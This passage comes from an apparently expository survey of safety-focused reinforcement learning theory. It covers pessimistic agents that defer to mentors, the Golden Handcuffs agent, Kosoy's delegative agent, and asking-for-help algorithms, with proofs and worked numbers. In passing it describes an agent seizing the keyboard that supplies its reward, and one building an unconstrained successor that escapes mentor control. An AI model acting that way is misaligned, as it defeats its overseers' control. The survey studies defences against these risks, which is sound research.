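and the probability of deferring goes to zero. They assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy both have positive prior weight, and that real rewards never fall below some fixed positive number. This last assumption ensures that the agent eventually stops deferring because of a worst case of zero.

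Worst-case planning does not permanently reduce the agent's reward, because all the environments in the set eventually make the same predictions as the true one about what will happen under the agent's own policy. Any environment that keeps predicting something different loses weight until it drops out of the set.

The rest of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and the mentor's value exceeds the agent's by more than 0.07 infinitely often. The agent then keeps deferring occasionally, so it learns to predict the mentor's next step, then the next two, then the next three, and so on. If the mentor's advantage came from those steps, even the agent's worst-case estimate would include it, and the agent would act the same way. So the advantage must always lie further ahead than the agent has learned to predict. But steps more than 34 ahead carry less than 3% of the discounted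 weight, which is too little to produce a gap of 0.07.

A pessimistic agent can also beat its mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, so the mentor's value is 0.75. An agent that alternated would fall below 0.75 each time it was about to play tails, since with $\gamma = 0.9$ its value would then be 0.737. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent plays heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever $\beta$ is. The example shows that the agent doesn't become indistinguishable from its mentor as $\beta$ approaches 1, which they had wondered about.

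### Respecting precedent

The main safety result concerns any event $E$ that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action, such as the robot driving off the roof. With high probability, the agent is never the one to make $E$ happen for the first time:

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ before it has happened}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

Here $\mu_E$ is an imagined environment that matches the true one until $E$ happens, and then gives zero reward forever. The proof has four steps.

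1. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ give the same probability to everything the agent sees. Their weights therefore keep the same ratio, and no amount of data can rule out $\mu_E$.
2. The weight of $\mu$ may dip through bad luck, but the chance that it ever falls to $1/c$ of its prior value is at most $1/c$. The weight of $\mu_E$ moves with it, so with high probability it always stays above $1-\beta$.
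3. A set that covers more than $\beta$ of the total weight can't leave out an environment with more than $1-\beta$, so $\mu_E$ is always in the set.
4. Causing $E$ therefore has a worst case of zero. The agent takes some action with a better worst case, or defers if there isn't one.

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior relies on the same kind of environment, with a punishment that the agent never tests. The threat of punishment kept AIXI on a useless policy, and here it keeps the pessimistic agent from doing anything unprecedented. Unlike the dogmatic agent, the pessimist has a mentor, who may cause $E$ and show that nothing terrible follows.

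The designers don't need to be able to define the event they fear if they can put an upper limit on the computation required to recognise it. They can then give the agent a class containing every environment that a program can simulate within a suitable limit, such as polynomial time. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Cohen gives "everyone is probably about to be dead" as an example of such an event.

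Let $E$ be the event that the agent takes an action its mentor would never take. If a program can recognise $E$ within the limit, the theorem implies that the probability of $E$ ever happening goes to zero as $\beta$ approaches 1.

The theorem covers actions that cause $E$ immediately. Cohen argues that it can also cover an action that causes $E$ an hour later, because "taking an action that will probably lead to $E$" is itself an event, and it happens at once. But recognising that event may take much more computation than recognising $E$, which could put it outside the class.

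High confidence also requires a $\beta$ very close to 1. If $\mu_E$ has a prior weight of one in a million and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, the theorem requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a while first. The agent's beliefs after this period would then serve as its prior, which might give the true environment much more weight.

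### A version small enough to run

The agent needs exact posterior weights for a huge class of environments, so no computer could run it except in very simple cases. Cohen advised a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, that built an approximation which needs no model of the environment. It modifies Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward from each action in each state. The team's agent keeps a distribution of estimates instead of a single one, and it chooses actions by a low quantile of that distribution, below the median.

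The pessimistic agent was tested in a small grid with a cliff around the edge, where rewards and movements were partly random. Stepping over the cliff gave a reward of 0 forever. The mentor moved at random but safely. The agent eventually stopped asking for help, earned more than the mentor, and never fell off.

The test shows only that an approximate form of pessimism can work in an easy case, where the agent keeps returning to the same squares and can learn which moves are safe in each. Cohen and Hutter remark that in such a world it may be enough to copy actions the mentor has already taken in the same state. Their theory is meant for environments where the agent hardly ever sees the same situation twice.

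In the harder case, an agent must work out how uncertain it is about situations it has never met, and do so with little computation. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) addresses this with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The usual computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points $n$, and Cohen's version reduces this to roughly $n \log n$. Cohen's essay *Safety cases for Pessimism* also proposes training an adversary to construct a world that fits the data almost as well as the best model but gives the agent as little reward as possible. The agent then practises in that world, where it can try novel actions and face the consequences without doing harm.

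### Golden Handcuffs

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen described an agent that gets its caution from an ordinary Bayesian average. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs also allow a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designers choose.

1. At random times, one of its mentors takes over for a long stretch, called a rollout. On the schedule given in the last section, rollouts become rarer but slightly longer over time.
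2. Between rollouts, the agent calculates $V^*_\xi(h_{<t})$, the highest value that any policy has in its mixture. If this is $-1$ or below, a mentor acts.
3. Otherwise the agent takes the Bayes-optimal action, which it plans as if no mentor would ever interrupt.

The name comes from the effect of good experience. A newly started agent knows little, so almost any action might lead to $-L$, and new actions are at no particular disadvantage. A long run of good rewards removes this risk from the agent's routine actions, but not from actions it has never tried, because environments that behave normally until the first such action and then give $-L$ forever still fit everything the agent has observed.

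Suppose $L = 1{,}000$ and the agent's routine gives 0.9 per step. A new scheme can add at most 0.1 per step. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to the scheme leading to $-1{,}000$ per step forever, the scheme's value is at most $1 - 1{,}001p$ per step, so the agent will try it only if $p$ is below about 0.0001. An agent whose routine gave only 0.1 would accept a risk nine times as large. A similar asymmetry protected Mentee in the grid test, where any unseen cell might hold a trap with a reward of $-30$.

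The override in step 2 needs a larger risk. With $L = 1{,}000$, a probability of 0.2% that every course of action leads to $-L$ forever is enough to push the predicted value down to $-1$. Since real rewards are never negative, the environments that expect $-L$ keep making wrong predictions and losing weight. Ebtekar and Cohen use this to prove that the expected number of steps with such a low predicted value is at most

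$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

With $L = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound is about 7 million steps, and it grows in proportion to $L$.

### How often it falls short of its best mentor

The capability theorem counts the steps at which the agent's value is at least $\varepsilon$ below that of its best mentor, if that mentor took over at that moment. For every $\varepsilon > 0$,

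$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\#\left\{t \le T : \max_\tau V^\tau_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_\mu(h_{<t}) \ge \varepsilon\right\}\right]}{T^{2/3+\varepsilon}} \to 0 \quad \text{as } T \to \infty.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\tau$ ranges over the mentors that the agent picks with probability at least $\varepsilon/\log T$. The fraction of such steps therefore tends to zero. The theorem requires the true environment to have positive prior weight. Like the 2020 result, it doesn't compare the agent with a mentor who had been in charge from the start.

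The exponent comes from a trade-off in how often rollouts start. If they start with probability $t^{-a}$, they take up roughly $T^{1-a}$ of the first $T$ steps, apart from a logarithmic factor. A larger $a$ makes rollouts rarer, so the agent learns about its mentors more slowly, and the loss from this grows like $T^{2a}$. The two are equal when $a = 1/3$, which makes both $T^{2/3}$.

Ebtekar and Cohen also give an explicit bound on the sum of the squared shortfalls. With a single mentor, its largest term is $4(L+2)^2\,T^{2/3}\ln(1/w(\mu))$. For $L = 1{,}000$ and a 100-bit environment, this is about $2.8 \times 10^8 \times T^{2/3}$. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the sum is at most $T$, and the bound doesn't improve on that until about step $2 \times 10^{25}$. The real agent might do well much sooner, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

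### Novelty as a short stopping rule

Ebtekar and Cohen describe when the override applies using a measure of novelty called stopping complexity. The stopping complexity of the agent's history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history bit by bit from the beginning and halts exactly at the present moment, without reading any further. "Halt the first time anyone presses the red button" is a short program, so the first press has low stopping complexity. Most moments in a long routine have no distinguishing feature, so the program has to identify them in a longer way, such as by counting to step 48,316,207.

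Each such program corresponds to an environment in which everything is normal until the program halts, after which the reward is $-L$ forever. A short program gives this environment a substantial weight. If the stopping complexity is low enough, the predicted value falls to $-1$ or below and a mentor acts. (The exact theorem sums $2^{-\text{length}}$ over all programs that halt at that moment, not just the shortest.) When the agent acts for itself, it never picks an action that would bring it to such a moment.

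The safety guarantee follows from this. For an event $E$, let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell, for any history, whether $E$ has just occurred. There is a constant $C$, which depends on the programming language but not on $E$ or $L$, such that if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the optimising policy never causes $E$ until one of the mentors has done so. Every extra bit in the description of the event therefore doubles the required $L$. Repeated events get some protection too. If $L$ is 1,024 times the required size, the optimising policy can't cause any of the first 37 occurrences.

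This improves on the 2020 theorem because it holds with certainty instead of high probability, and the required $L$ doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is. The 2020 proof adds a punishment only to the true environment, which may have a tiny weight, while Ebtekar and Cohen add one to every environment that fits the data. Their safety proof doesn't need the true environment to be in the class, so the objection that the real world is too complex to be in the class applies only to the capability theorem.

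If the mentors are short programs, $E$ can be the event that the agent takes an action that none of them would ever take, and a large enough $L$ rules this out completely. A human mentor isn't a short program, so with human mentors the designers could rely on the guarantee only for particular harms that are simple to describe.

Even for those harms, the guarantee has a price that follows from the same result. "The agent takes an action" is also an event, with a very short description, and it occurs at every step. Suppose the designers want protection from a harm whose description is 40 bits longer. The result for repeated events then prevents the optimising policy from acting at step $t$ unless

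$$t\,(\log_2(t+1))^2 > 2^{40},$$

which first happens at about step 1.2 billion. Until then, a mentor has to choose every action. Forty bits is five characters of ordinary text, and each further bit nearly doubles the wait.

### A schedule that takes a trillion steps

The random rollouts also take up mentors' time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a rollout at step $t$ lasts $\ln t/0.06$ steps. The agent then waits $t^{1/3}$ steps on average before the next one starts. The share of steps spent in rollouts near step $t$ is the rollout length divided by the sum of the rollout length and the average wait.

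| Step | Length of a rollout | Average wait | Share of steps in rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 13.8 / 0.06 ≈ 230 | 100 | 230 / 330 ≈ 70% |
| $10^9$ | 20.7 / 0.06 ≈ 345 | 1,000 | 345 / 1,345 ≈ 26% |
| $10^{12}$ | 27.6 / 0.06 ≈ 461 | 10,000 | 461 / 10,461 ≈ 4% |

At one step per second, the agent reaches step one million after 12 days, step one billion after 32 years and step one trillion after about 32,000 years. So over a whole human career, mentors could be in control more than a quarter of the time, even without any overrides. This is consistent with the theorem that deferring fades out, which covers only the limit as $t$ goes to infinity. A limit theorem can show that a design has no permanent flaw, but judging whether the design would be useful requires a calculation with specific numbers.

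If the designers made rollouts a hundred times rarer, the share would still go to zero. But the agent would learn about its mentors more slowly, and the largest term in the capability bound would be 10,000 times larger.

### How much caution can a useful agent afford?

Cohen acknowledged this problem in his 2020 post. He wrote that a more pessimistic agent would almost certainly be less likely to surpass its mentor, and that he didn't know how useful the agent would be at a level where people could be confident in its safety. Rohin Shah commented on the post that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might always defer and be useless. The limit theorem rules out permanent deferral, because for any $\beta$ below 1 the agent defers less and less. But the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, so Shah's worry stands for any realistic lifetime.

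Cohen and Hutter give an informal argument for optimism. A 99% pessimist can exploit any pattern that it is more than 99% sure is real, and they suggest, with some hesitation, that people "very often" fail to notice such patterns in what they have seen. This is plausible at 99%, but safety in the example above required $\beta$ to be 0.99999999, and far fewer patterns are that certain.

Cohen thinks that much less pessimism would be enough in some important cases. Suppose an agent has two explanations for its rewards. Either it is rewarded for satisfying its operators, or it is rewarded when someone presses certain keys on a certain keyboard. If it acts only on the keyboard explanation, it may seize the keyboard. But if its set of plausible environments includes both explanations, seizing the keyboard has a low worst-case value, because doing so would not satisfy the operators. $\beta$ only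 has to be high enough for the set to include both. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as motivation and don't claim that it settles the matter.

In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen suggests ways to make a pessimistic agent less overcautious. More training data would show the agent that some courses of action are fine. The agent could also be pessimistic about only one question, such as whether it is lying, and neutral about everything else. If it was still too cautious, he argues, it would at least fail gracefully instead of catastrophically. That is a good reason to try pessimism first, although a company that found its agent useless might reduce the pessimism.

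The Golden Handcuffs agent isn't computable, because its prior covers every environment that a program can generate. Ebtekar and Cohen say the methods from the 2020 paper could adapt it to events that a program can recognise quickly, but they expect the result to be very slow. They hope instead to adapt neural networks, and cite recent work that attributes the success of these networks to how well they approximate ideal Bayesian prediction. Ebtekar and Cohen haven't tested the agent, and say experiments will have to show whether any setting of $L$ is both safe and useful.

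Another drawback is that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad. If $E$ is a medical discovery beyond the mentors' abilities, the theorem rules it out for the optimising policy as firmly as it would a disaster. One reader of Cohen's 2020 post made the related point that even extreme circumstances could not rouse such an agent to extreme action. In an emergency, it would have to leave any unprecedented response to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen reply that more capable or more adventurous mentors might help, if formal verification could show that they were safe. That would shift the problem to the mentors, who would have to be capable of whatever discoveries the designers wanted from the agent.

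The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who later took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor, a problem Ebtekar and Cohen leave to future work. Their theorem helps a little, because if "the agent has started another agent" has a short enough description, the optimising policy will never be the first to start one. But that protection is weaker or gone if a mentor has ever started a harmless program that fits the description.

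Finally, both agents depend on mentors who never cause the harm. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers still need to study how feasible this is, because each mentor inherits a situation that other policies created. A rollout can begin at any moment, including when the agent is halfway through doing something. A driver who would never cause an accident when starting from rest might cause one after taking over a car at full speed. If a mentor causes the harm even once, the agent has a precedent for it.

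AIXI Labs, a safety organisation inspired by Cohen's work on conservative agents, plans to develop such agents further and build practical versions for language-model agents. In the discussion of its announcement, a critic objected that AIXI treats reward as the goal itself, while developers use it to signal the behaviour they want, so systems trained in the usual way may not come to resemble AIXI. Elsewhere in the discussion, one of the founders called language models the best known approximation to AIXI. If the critic is right, the safety theorems might not apply to such systems, and an approximate pessimist would need to be tested in situations that are new to it.

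## Can the agent earn as much as the mentor would have earned from the start?

Mentee's theorem compares the agent with its mentor from whatever situation the agent has reached, so it overlooks damage already done. A stricter test starts both in the same state, lets each follow its own course for $T$ steps, and compares their total rewards:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s^m_t, a^m_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

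Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the agent's states and actions, and the superscript $m$ marks the mentor's.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two states. In the first state, action $a$ keeps the agent where it is, with a reward of 1 per step. Action $b$ moves it to the second state, where the reward is 0 forever. Suppose the mentor always takes $a$ and the agent takes $b$ immediately. The agent still collects 1 on the first step, because the reward depends on the state in which it acts. After 1,000 steps the mentor has 1,000 and the agent has 1, so the agent's regret is 999.

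The same behaviour looks nearly perfect when measured along the agent's own history. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent's value at step 1 is 0.1 and the mentor's is 1, a gap of 0.9. There is no gap from step 2 on, because the mentor couldn't earn anything from the second state either. The gaps over all 1,000 steps add up to 0.9, which is less than one step's reward.

Much of reinforcement learning theory makes a similar allowance. Kosoy points out that many regret bounds divide time into episodes and compare the agent with the best policy for the current episode, taking the results of earlier episodes as given. An agent that falls into a trap in the first episode can still have low regret by this measure.

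No agent can pass the stricter test without help, because $a$ and $b$ might be swapped (the heaven-or-hell problem). Here, asking a mentor who knows which action is safe one question would be enough. In larger environments, the agent needs to know when to ask and must keep the number of questions manageable.

### Learning from the advisor what is safe

In Kosoy's setting, the agent either picks an action itself or delegates, in which case an advisor picks the action and the agent sees the choice. The environment has finitely many states and actions. The agent considers $N$ hypotheses, equally likely at first, and each describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. Kosoy's agent can therefore infer danger from what the advisor avoids, while Mentee can't, because it treats the environment and its mentor's behavior as independent.

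The advisor doesn't have to be good at the task. Kosoy calls an action safe if it doesn't lower the reward attainable in the long run, which means that it maximises

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} Q(s, a, \gamma),$$

where $Q(s,a,\gamma)$ is the value of taking $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. A ten-step detour is safe, because its cost becomes negligible as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but entering a trap is not. An advisor is "$\varepsilon$-sane" if, in every state, it takes only safe actions and has a probability above $\varepsilon$ of taking one that is optimal in the long run. In a bandit every arm is safe, so even an advisor who picks arms at random is sane.

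The agent works as follows.

1. It draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps, as in Thompson sampling.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in this state. If every remaining hypothesis allows this, the agent goes ahead. If even one hypothesis rules it out, the agent delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs on the result, including the advisor's choice if it delegated, and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$.

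If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, it spends the rest of the interval taking actions that all the remaining hypotheses allow, and delegates to the mentor when no such action exists.

Suppose Kosoy's agent faces the machine that Mentee broke by pressing its button. The agent thinks the button is equally likely to be good (pressing it raises the reward) or bad. It knows that the advisor would press a good button on one step in ten and would never press a bad one. When the agent draws the hypothesis "good", it wants to press the button, but the advisor would never do so if the button were bad, so the agent delegates.

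If the button is good, the advisor presses it after about ten delegated steps on average. If the button is bad, each delegated step on which the advisor leaves it alone is slight evidence against "good". After 44 such steps the probability of "good" is below 1%, so with $\eta = 0.01$ the agent discards that hypothesis and never presses the button. The remaining risk, with a probability of about 1%, is that the button is good and the advisor happens not to press it in 44 steps. The agent would then miss the better reward, but it wouldn't break the machine.

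The agent can't keep delegating forever. It delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about the advisor, so seeing the advisor's choice is informative. Kosoy proves that when $\varepsilon$ is small, each delegation yields information of order at least $\eta\varepsilon$ in expectation. The agent starts with $\ln N$ units of uncertainty, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$.

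### Why the agent can become optimal

Kosoy measures regret against the best policy from the starting state, which is a higher standard than matching the advisor. With rewards scaled so that the best possible total is 1, the agent's regret, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most a constant times

$$\eta N \;+\; \frac{c}{m} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,m\ln N}{\eta}} \;+\; \frac{(1-\gamma)\,m\ln N}{\eta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + |\mathcal{A}|\right).$$

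Here $m$ is the number of steps for which the agent follows each draw, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $c$ measures how much a recoverable mistake can cost. The terms, from left to right, cover

- the chance of discarding the true hypothesis,
- the cost of ending an interval in a worse state than necessary,
- the reward lost while learning which hypothesis is true,
- the reward lost through delegation.

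Longer intervals reduce the $c/m$ term but increase the reward lost to learning and delegation. A lower threshold makes the agent less likely to discard the truth but more likely to delegate. If $\eta$ shrinks like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $m$ grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, all four terms shrink like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. If we ignore constants, an agent with $\gamma = 0.9999$, which looks about 10,000 steps ahead, loses a tenth of the attainable reward and delegates about ten times. An agent that looks 100 million steps ahead loses a hundredth and delegates about 100 times.

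The regret bound for each hypothesis, however, contains a factor of $N^{3/2}$, which is already about 32 for ten hypotheses. This factor alone makes the bound vacuous unless the agent looks more than a million steps ahead. The designers also have to choose $\eta$ and $m$ in advance for a particular discount factor $\gamma$, and some regret remains for any fixed $\gamma$.

The agent can do better than its advisor because it learns from the advisor which actions are safe and finds out for itself which of these earns the most. In the two-armed bandit, an agent that always delegated to a coin-flipping advisor would never do better than the advisor. Kosoy's agent learns that both arms are safe and settles on the better one, as Mentee did. The condition involving $\varepsilon$ is necessary because if the advisor never took the best action in some state, the agent could not learn that that action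 was safe.

### How much the advisor has to know

This assumption is weaker than the one Kosoy started from. In the earlier essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent can face any environment from a countable list, and the advisor may sometimes blunder, but less and less as the agent looks further ahead. A reader explained in a comment that an agent that looks $t$ steps ahead may delegate about $t^{2/3}$ times, so the loss from each delegation has to shrink faster than $t^{-2/3}$. Over a million steps, the agent may delegate about 10,000 times, so each delegation can lose, on average, only a small fraction of a ten-thousandth of the attainable reward. The essay also required the advisor to be more likely to take the best action than any other, a requirement that *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* dropped in October 2017.

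A sane advisor still has to know a lot. If the same action is a trap in one environment and essential for high reward in another, and nothing distinguishes the two beforehand, an advisor can be sane in both only by knowing which one it is in. For uncertain advisors, the earlier essay offers a fallback in which the agent becomes Bayes-optimal relative to the advisor's beliefs. The essay calls this "arguably the best we can expect". In the two-door example, an advisor who is 90% sure which door is good can pass on that confidence, but the agent still has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong door.

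The definition of a safe action is also stricter than it sounds. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of bursting at each step until someone repairs it, and a burst dam ends all reward. Each step of delay lowers the long-run attainable reward by 1%, so starting the repair immediately is the only safe action. An advisor who sometimes pauses to think doesn't count as sane in this environment, although most people would call that careful.

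The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, announced the work in *New paper* (2019). MIRI wrote that the models still make "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions", but that Kosoy believes they already capture some of the most essential features of the problem.

Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, get a better rate from a different kind of help. Their learner can specify a policy and request a record of what happens when something else carries it out. In a large class of environments with traps, their algorithm's regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, and the requested records contain only about $\log T$ steps in total. Ignoring constants, that is a regret of 100 and about nine recorded steps at $T = 10{,}000$. The algorithm also did better than two standard ones, R-Max and UCRL, in small grid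 worlds. But the learner may specify a policy that leads into a trap, so someone has to be able to try it out harmlessly, for example in an accurate simulator, whereas a sane advisor only has to act well in the situation at hand.

### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Both results require a finite number of states, and Plaut and colleagues note that both regret bounds grow in proportion to that number. An agent can eventually ask about every state if there are finitely many. But an agent in the real world rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so it has to apply what it learned in one state to others.

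In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) study an agent that, at each step, sees an input, chooses an action, and survives with a probability that depends on both. The chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these probabilities. The agent can ask its mentor what to do, but it never observes the probabilities. They proved that any agent either keeps asking on a constant share of steps or, in the worst case, is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

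The proof uses an environment in which each answer is useful only for a small range of inputs. For example, the inputs could be random numbers between 0 and 1, with that range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, averaging 1 in 40,000. The safe action varies at random from section to section, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others.

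If the agent takes a million steps and asks 100 questions, the questions cover at most 1% of the sections. In the others the agent can only guess, so it takes the risky action on about 495,000 steps. The risks add up to about 12, so the agent survives with probability about $e^{-12}$, or a few in a million. The mentor knows the safe action everywhere and is certain to survive. For longer runs, the proof uses more sections. Their number grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps, so the agent's survival probability goes to zero as runs get longer.

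The agent still fails even though the risk changes smoothly from one input to the next, because the mentor's rule is too complicated to learn from a few examples. The rule switches between the two actions thousands of times without any pattern, and it becomes more complicated as the run gets longer. The positive results depend on the mentor's rule being simpler than this, as most rules that people follow are.

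### Asking when a state is unfamiliar

The positive result for reward first appeared in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (February 2025), and Plaut and colleagues published a revised version in 2026. The environment can have infinitely many states and irreversible changes, and the agent gets only one attempt, with no resets. Each state is a point in $n$-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each feature of the situation. The mentor always takes the same action in the same state. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never uses the rewards.

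The main assumption is that lessons carry over between similar states, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. Write $\pi^m(s)$ for the mentor's action in state $s$, and $P(s,a)$ for the probabilities of the next state after action $a$. Then for all states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\big\|P(s,\pi^m(s)) - P(s,\pi^m(s'))\big\|_{\mathrm{TV}} \;\le\; L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

The left side is the total variation distance, which is the most that the two probabilities of any event can differ. The assumption therefore limits the harm an agent can do in state $s$ by copying what the mentor would do in a nearby state $s'$. If $L = 1$ and the states are 0.01 apart, copying changes the probability of any immediate outcome, including a fatal one, by at most one percentage point.

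At each step, the agent predicts the mentor's action, using a standard learning algorithm trained on the mentor's earlier answers. Then it searches its record of unfamiliar states for the nearest one in which the mentor took the predicted action. If that state is within a distance $\varepsilon$, the agent takes the action without asking the mentor. Otherwise it asks, copies the mentor's action, and adds the state to the record. It also asks at random on a small share of steps, which keeps the predictions accurate.

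Familiarity depends on the predicted action as well as on the state. Suppose a car predicts that its mentor would drive on at a crossing. If the mentor drove on in a very similar situation before, the car drives on. If the mentor braked in every similar situation, the car asks the mentor, no matter how many such situations it has seen. The car can still act on a wrong prediction, but only if the same action was right in a very similar situation, which limits the harm.

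### From few mistakes to high reward

Plaut and colleagues prove their theorem through three reductions, each turning a guarantee for an easier problem into a guarantee for a harder one.

1. **From constant answers to occasional ones.** Start with a learner that sees the mentor's action after every prediction and makes at most $d$ mistakes in total. Now let it see the answer only with probability $k/T$ at each step, and learn only from those steps. The expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps is then at most $dT/k$.
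2. **From few mistakes to little damage.** Add the rule about unfamiliar states. Each remaining mistake now shifts the probabilities of what happens next by at most $L\varepsilon$, so the total damage is at most $L\varepsilon$ times the number of mistakes.
3. **From little damage to high reward.** If the total damage is $D$, then at every step the probabilities of the agent's being in any set of states are within $D$ of the mentor's. The agent therefore loses at most $D$ per step by being in worse states, plus at most 1 for each mistake.

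The last reduction requires no change to the algorithm. It also eases a problem with the pessimistic agents, whose mentors may have to take over in situations they would never have got into on their own. When $D$ is small, the agent rarely reaches states that the mentor would not have reached alone.

Suppose $T = 10{,}000$, with one feature, two actions, $L = 1$ and $d = 1$. The theorem's settings are $k = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The agent then makes about ten mistakes, which do at most $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$ damage in total. The regret is at most $10 + 10{,}000 \times 0.1 = 1{,}010$, about a tenth of the highest possible reward. The agent asks roughly 1,000 questions at random and another 200 or so about unfamiliar states, since about 100 points for each action cover the range from 0 to 1 at intervals of 0.01.

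### The cost of many features

For $n$ features, Plaut and colleagues set $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and prove that the regret and the expected number of questions both grow no faster than

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

apart from constants and a logarithmic factor in the regret. This is always slower than $T$, so in the long run the agent loses a vanishing share of the reward and asks on a vanishing share of steps. With many features, though, the improvement over always asking is very slow:

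| Features ($n$) | Exponent | Questions in 10,000 steps | Steps until the agent asks on only 10% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 1,000 | $10^4$ |
| 2 | 5/6 | about 2,200 | $10^6$ |
| 10 | 21/22 | about 6,600 | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 201/202 | about 9,600 | $10^{202}$ |

These figures leave out the constants, which can make the bounds much worse. The bound on questions also contains the $n$th power of the greatest distance between any two states the agent meets. If that distance is 2, this factor is 2 for one feature and 1,024 for ten.

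The numbers grow so fast because the agent needs an answer near every state it might visit, and the number of points needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Traps don't cause this growth. According to Plaut and colleagues, Ortner and Ryabko found a regret bound with the same exponent in 2012 for infinite environments in which the agent can always recover. So a mentor removes the extra difficulty of irreversible mistakes, at least as measured by this exponent, but exploring a large space remains as hard as before.

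### Assumptions in place of a prior

Kosoy's agent has to compute probabilities for a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. Plaut and colleagues' agent keeps no such list, so the real world can be too complex to include in one. Their theorem needs other assumptions in place of the prior.

One assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. The number $d$ in the reductions is the class's Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. This dimension can be infinite even for simple rules, such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than some fixed distance", because the adversary can keep choosing distances in the range that is still in doubt. The theorem therefore has a second version based on the VC dimension, the largest number of situations to which the class can assign every possible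 pattern of actions. The braking rule has a VC dimension of 1, since no fixed distance makes the car brake for a far obstacle but not for a near one.

The second version also requires the environment to be "smooth", meaning that no set of next states can be more than $1/\sigma$ times as probable as under some fixed baseline distribution. An agent trapped in a set of states is certain to still be there at the next step, so the baseline must give that set a probability of at least $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.01$, each trap must have a baseline probability of at least 1%, so there can be at most 100 separate traps.

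A mentor who follows a written procedure based on a few measurements plausibly has a policy in a known, simple class. This is much less plausible for an experienced surgeon, who may also act differently on two occasions that look the same. The regret bound grows in proportion to $d$. With one feature and $d = 1{,}000$, it guarantees nothing until after $10^{12}$ steps, even if all other constants are 1.

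Local generalisation seems reasonable for many physical tasks. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they argue, a good description of the two cases would place them far apart. Local generalisation therefore depends on how the cases are described. Prescriptions for 10 mg and 100 mg of a drug, for example, differ by a single character, and an agent that treated them as similar could kill a patient.

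Some assumption like this is unavoidable. If any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, however familiar the state, an agent that rarely asks for help would almost certainly make a fatal mistake. Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't need to know $L$ or build the description, but it does need to observe the state completely and know its exact distance to earlier states. They compare knowing these distances to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which no one knows how to build. A designer who doesn't know $L$ also can't calculate the theorem's regret bound for a particular case, and so can't use the theorem to certify that an actual system is safe.

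Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one has no guarantee of beating a mediocre mentor, because it only tries to predict what the mentor would do. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it has to compute a finite set of policies that approximates the whole class. They suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start, so that the mentor wouldn't have to cover the whole space by answering questions.

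## Can a learned imitation stand in for the mentor?

All the agents so far need a mentor on call, and a mentor's time is scarce. A model of the mentor could act in the mentor's place, or a reward-seeking agent could be required to stay close to what the model would do. Plaut and colleagues' agent already predicts its mentor's actions, but it assumes that the mentor always does the same thing in the same state and that what it learns in one state applies to similar states. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) drops both assumptions. Its imitator copies a mentor who may choose actions at random, in an environment that never restarts. Earlier theorems about imitation assumed restarts, so no mistake was permanent.

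### Acting only as far as the models agree

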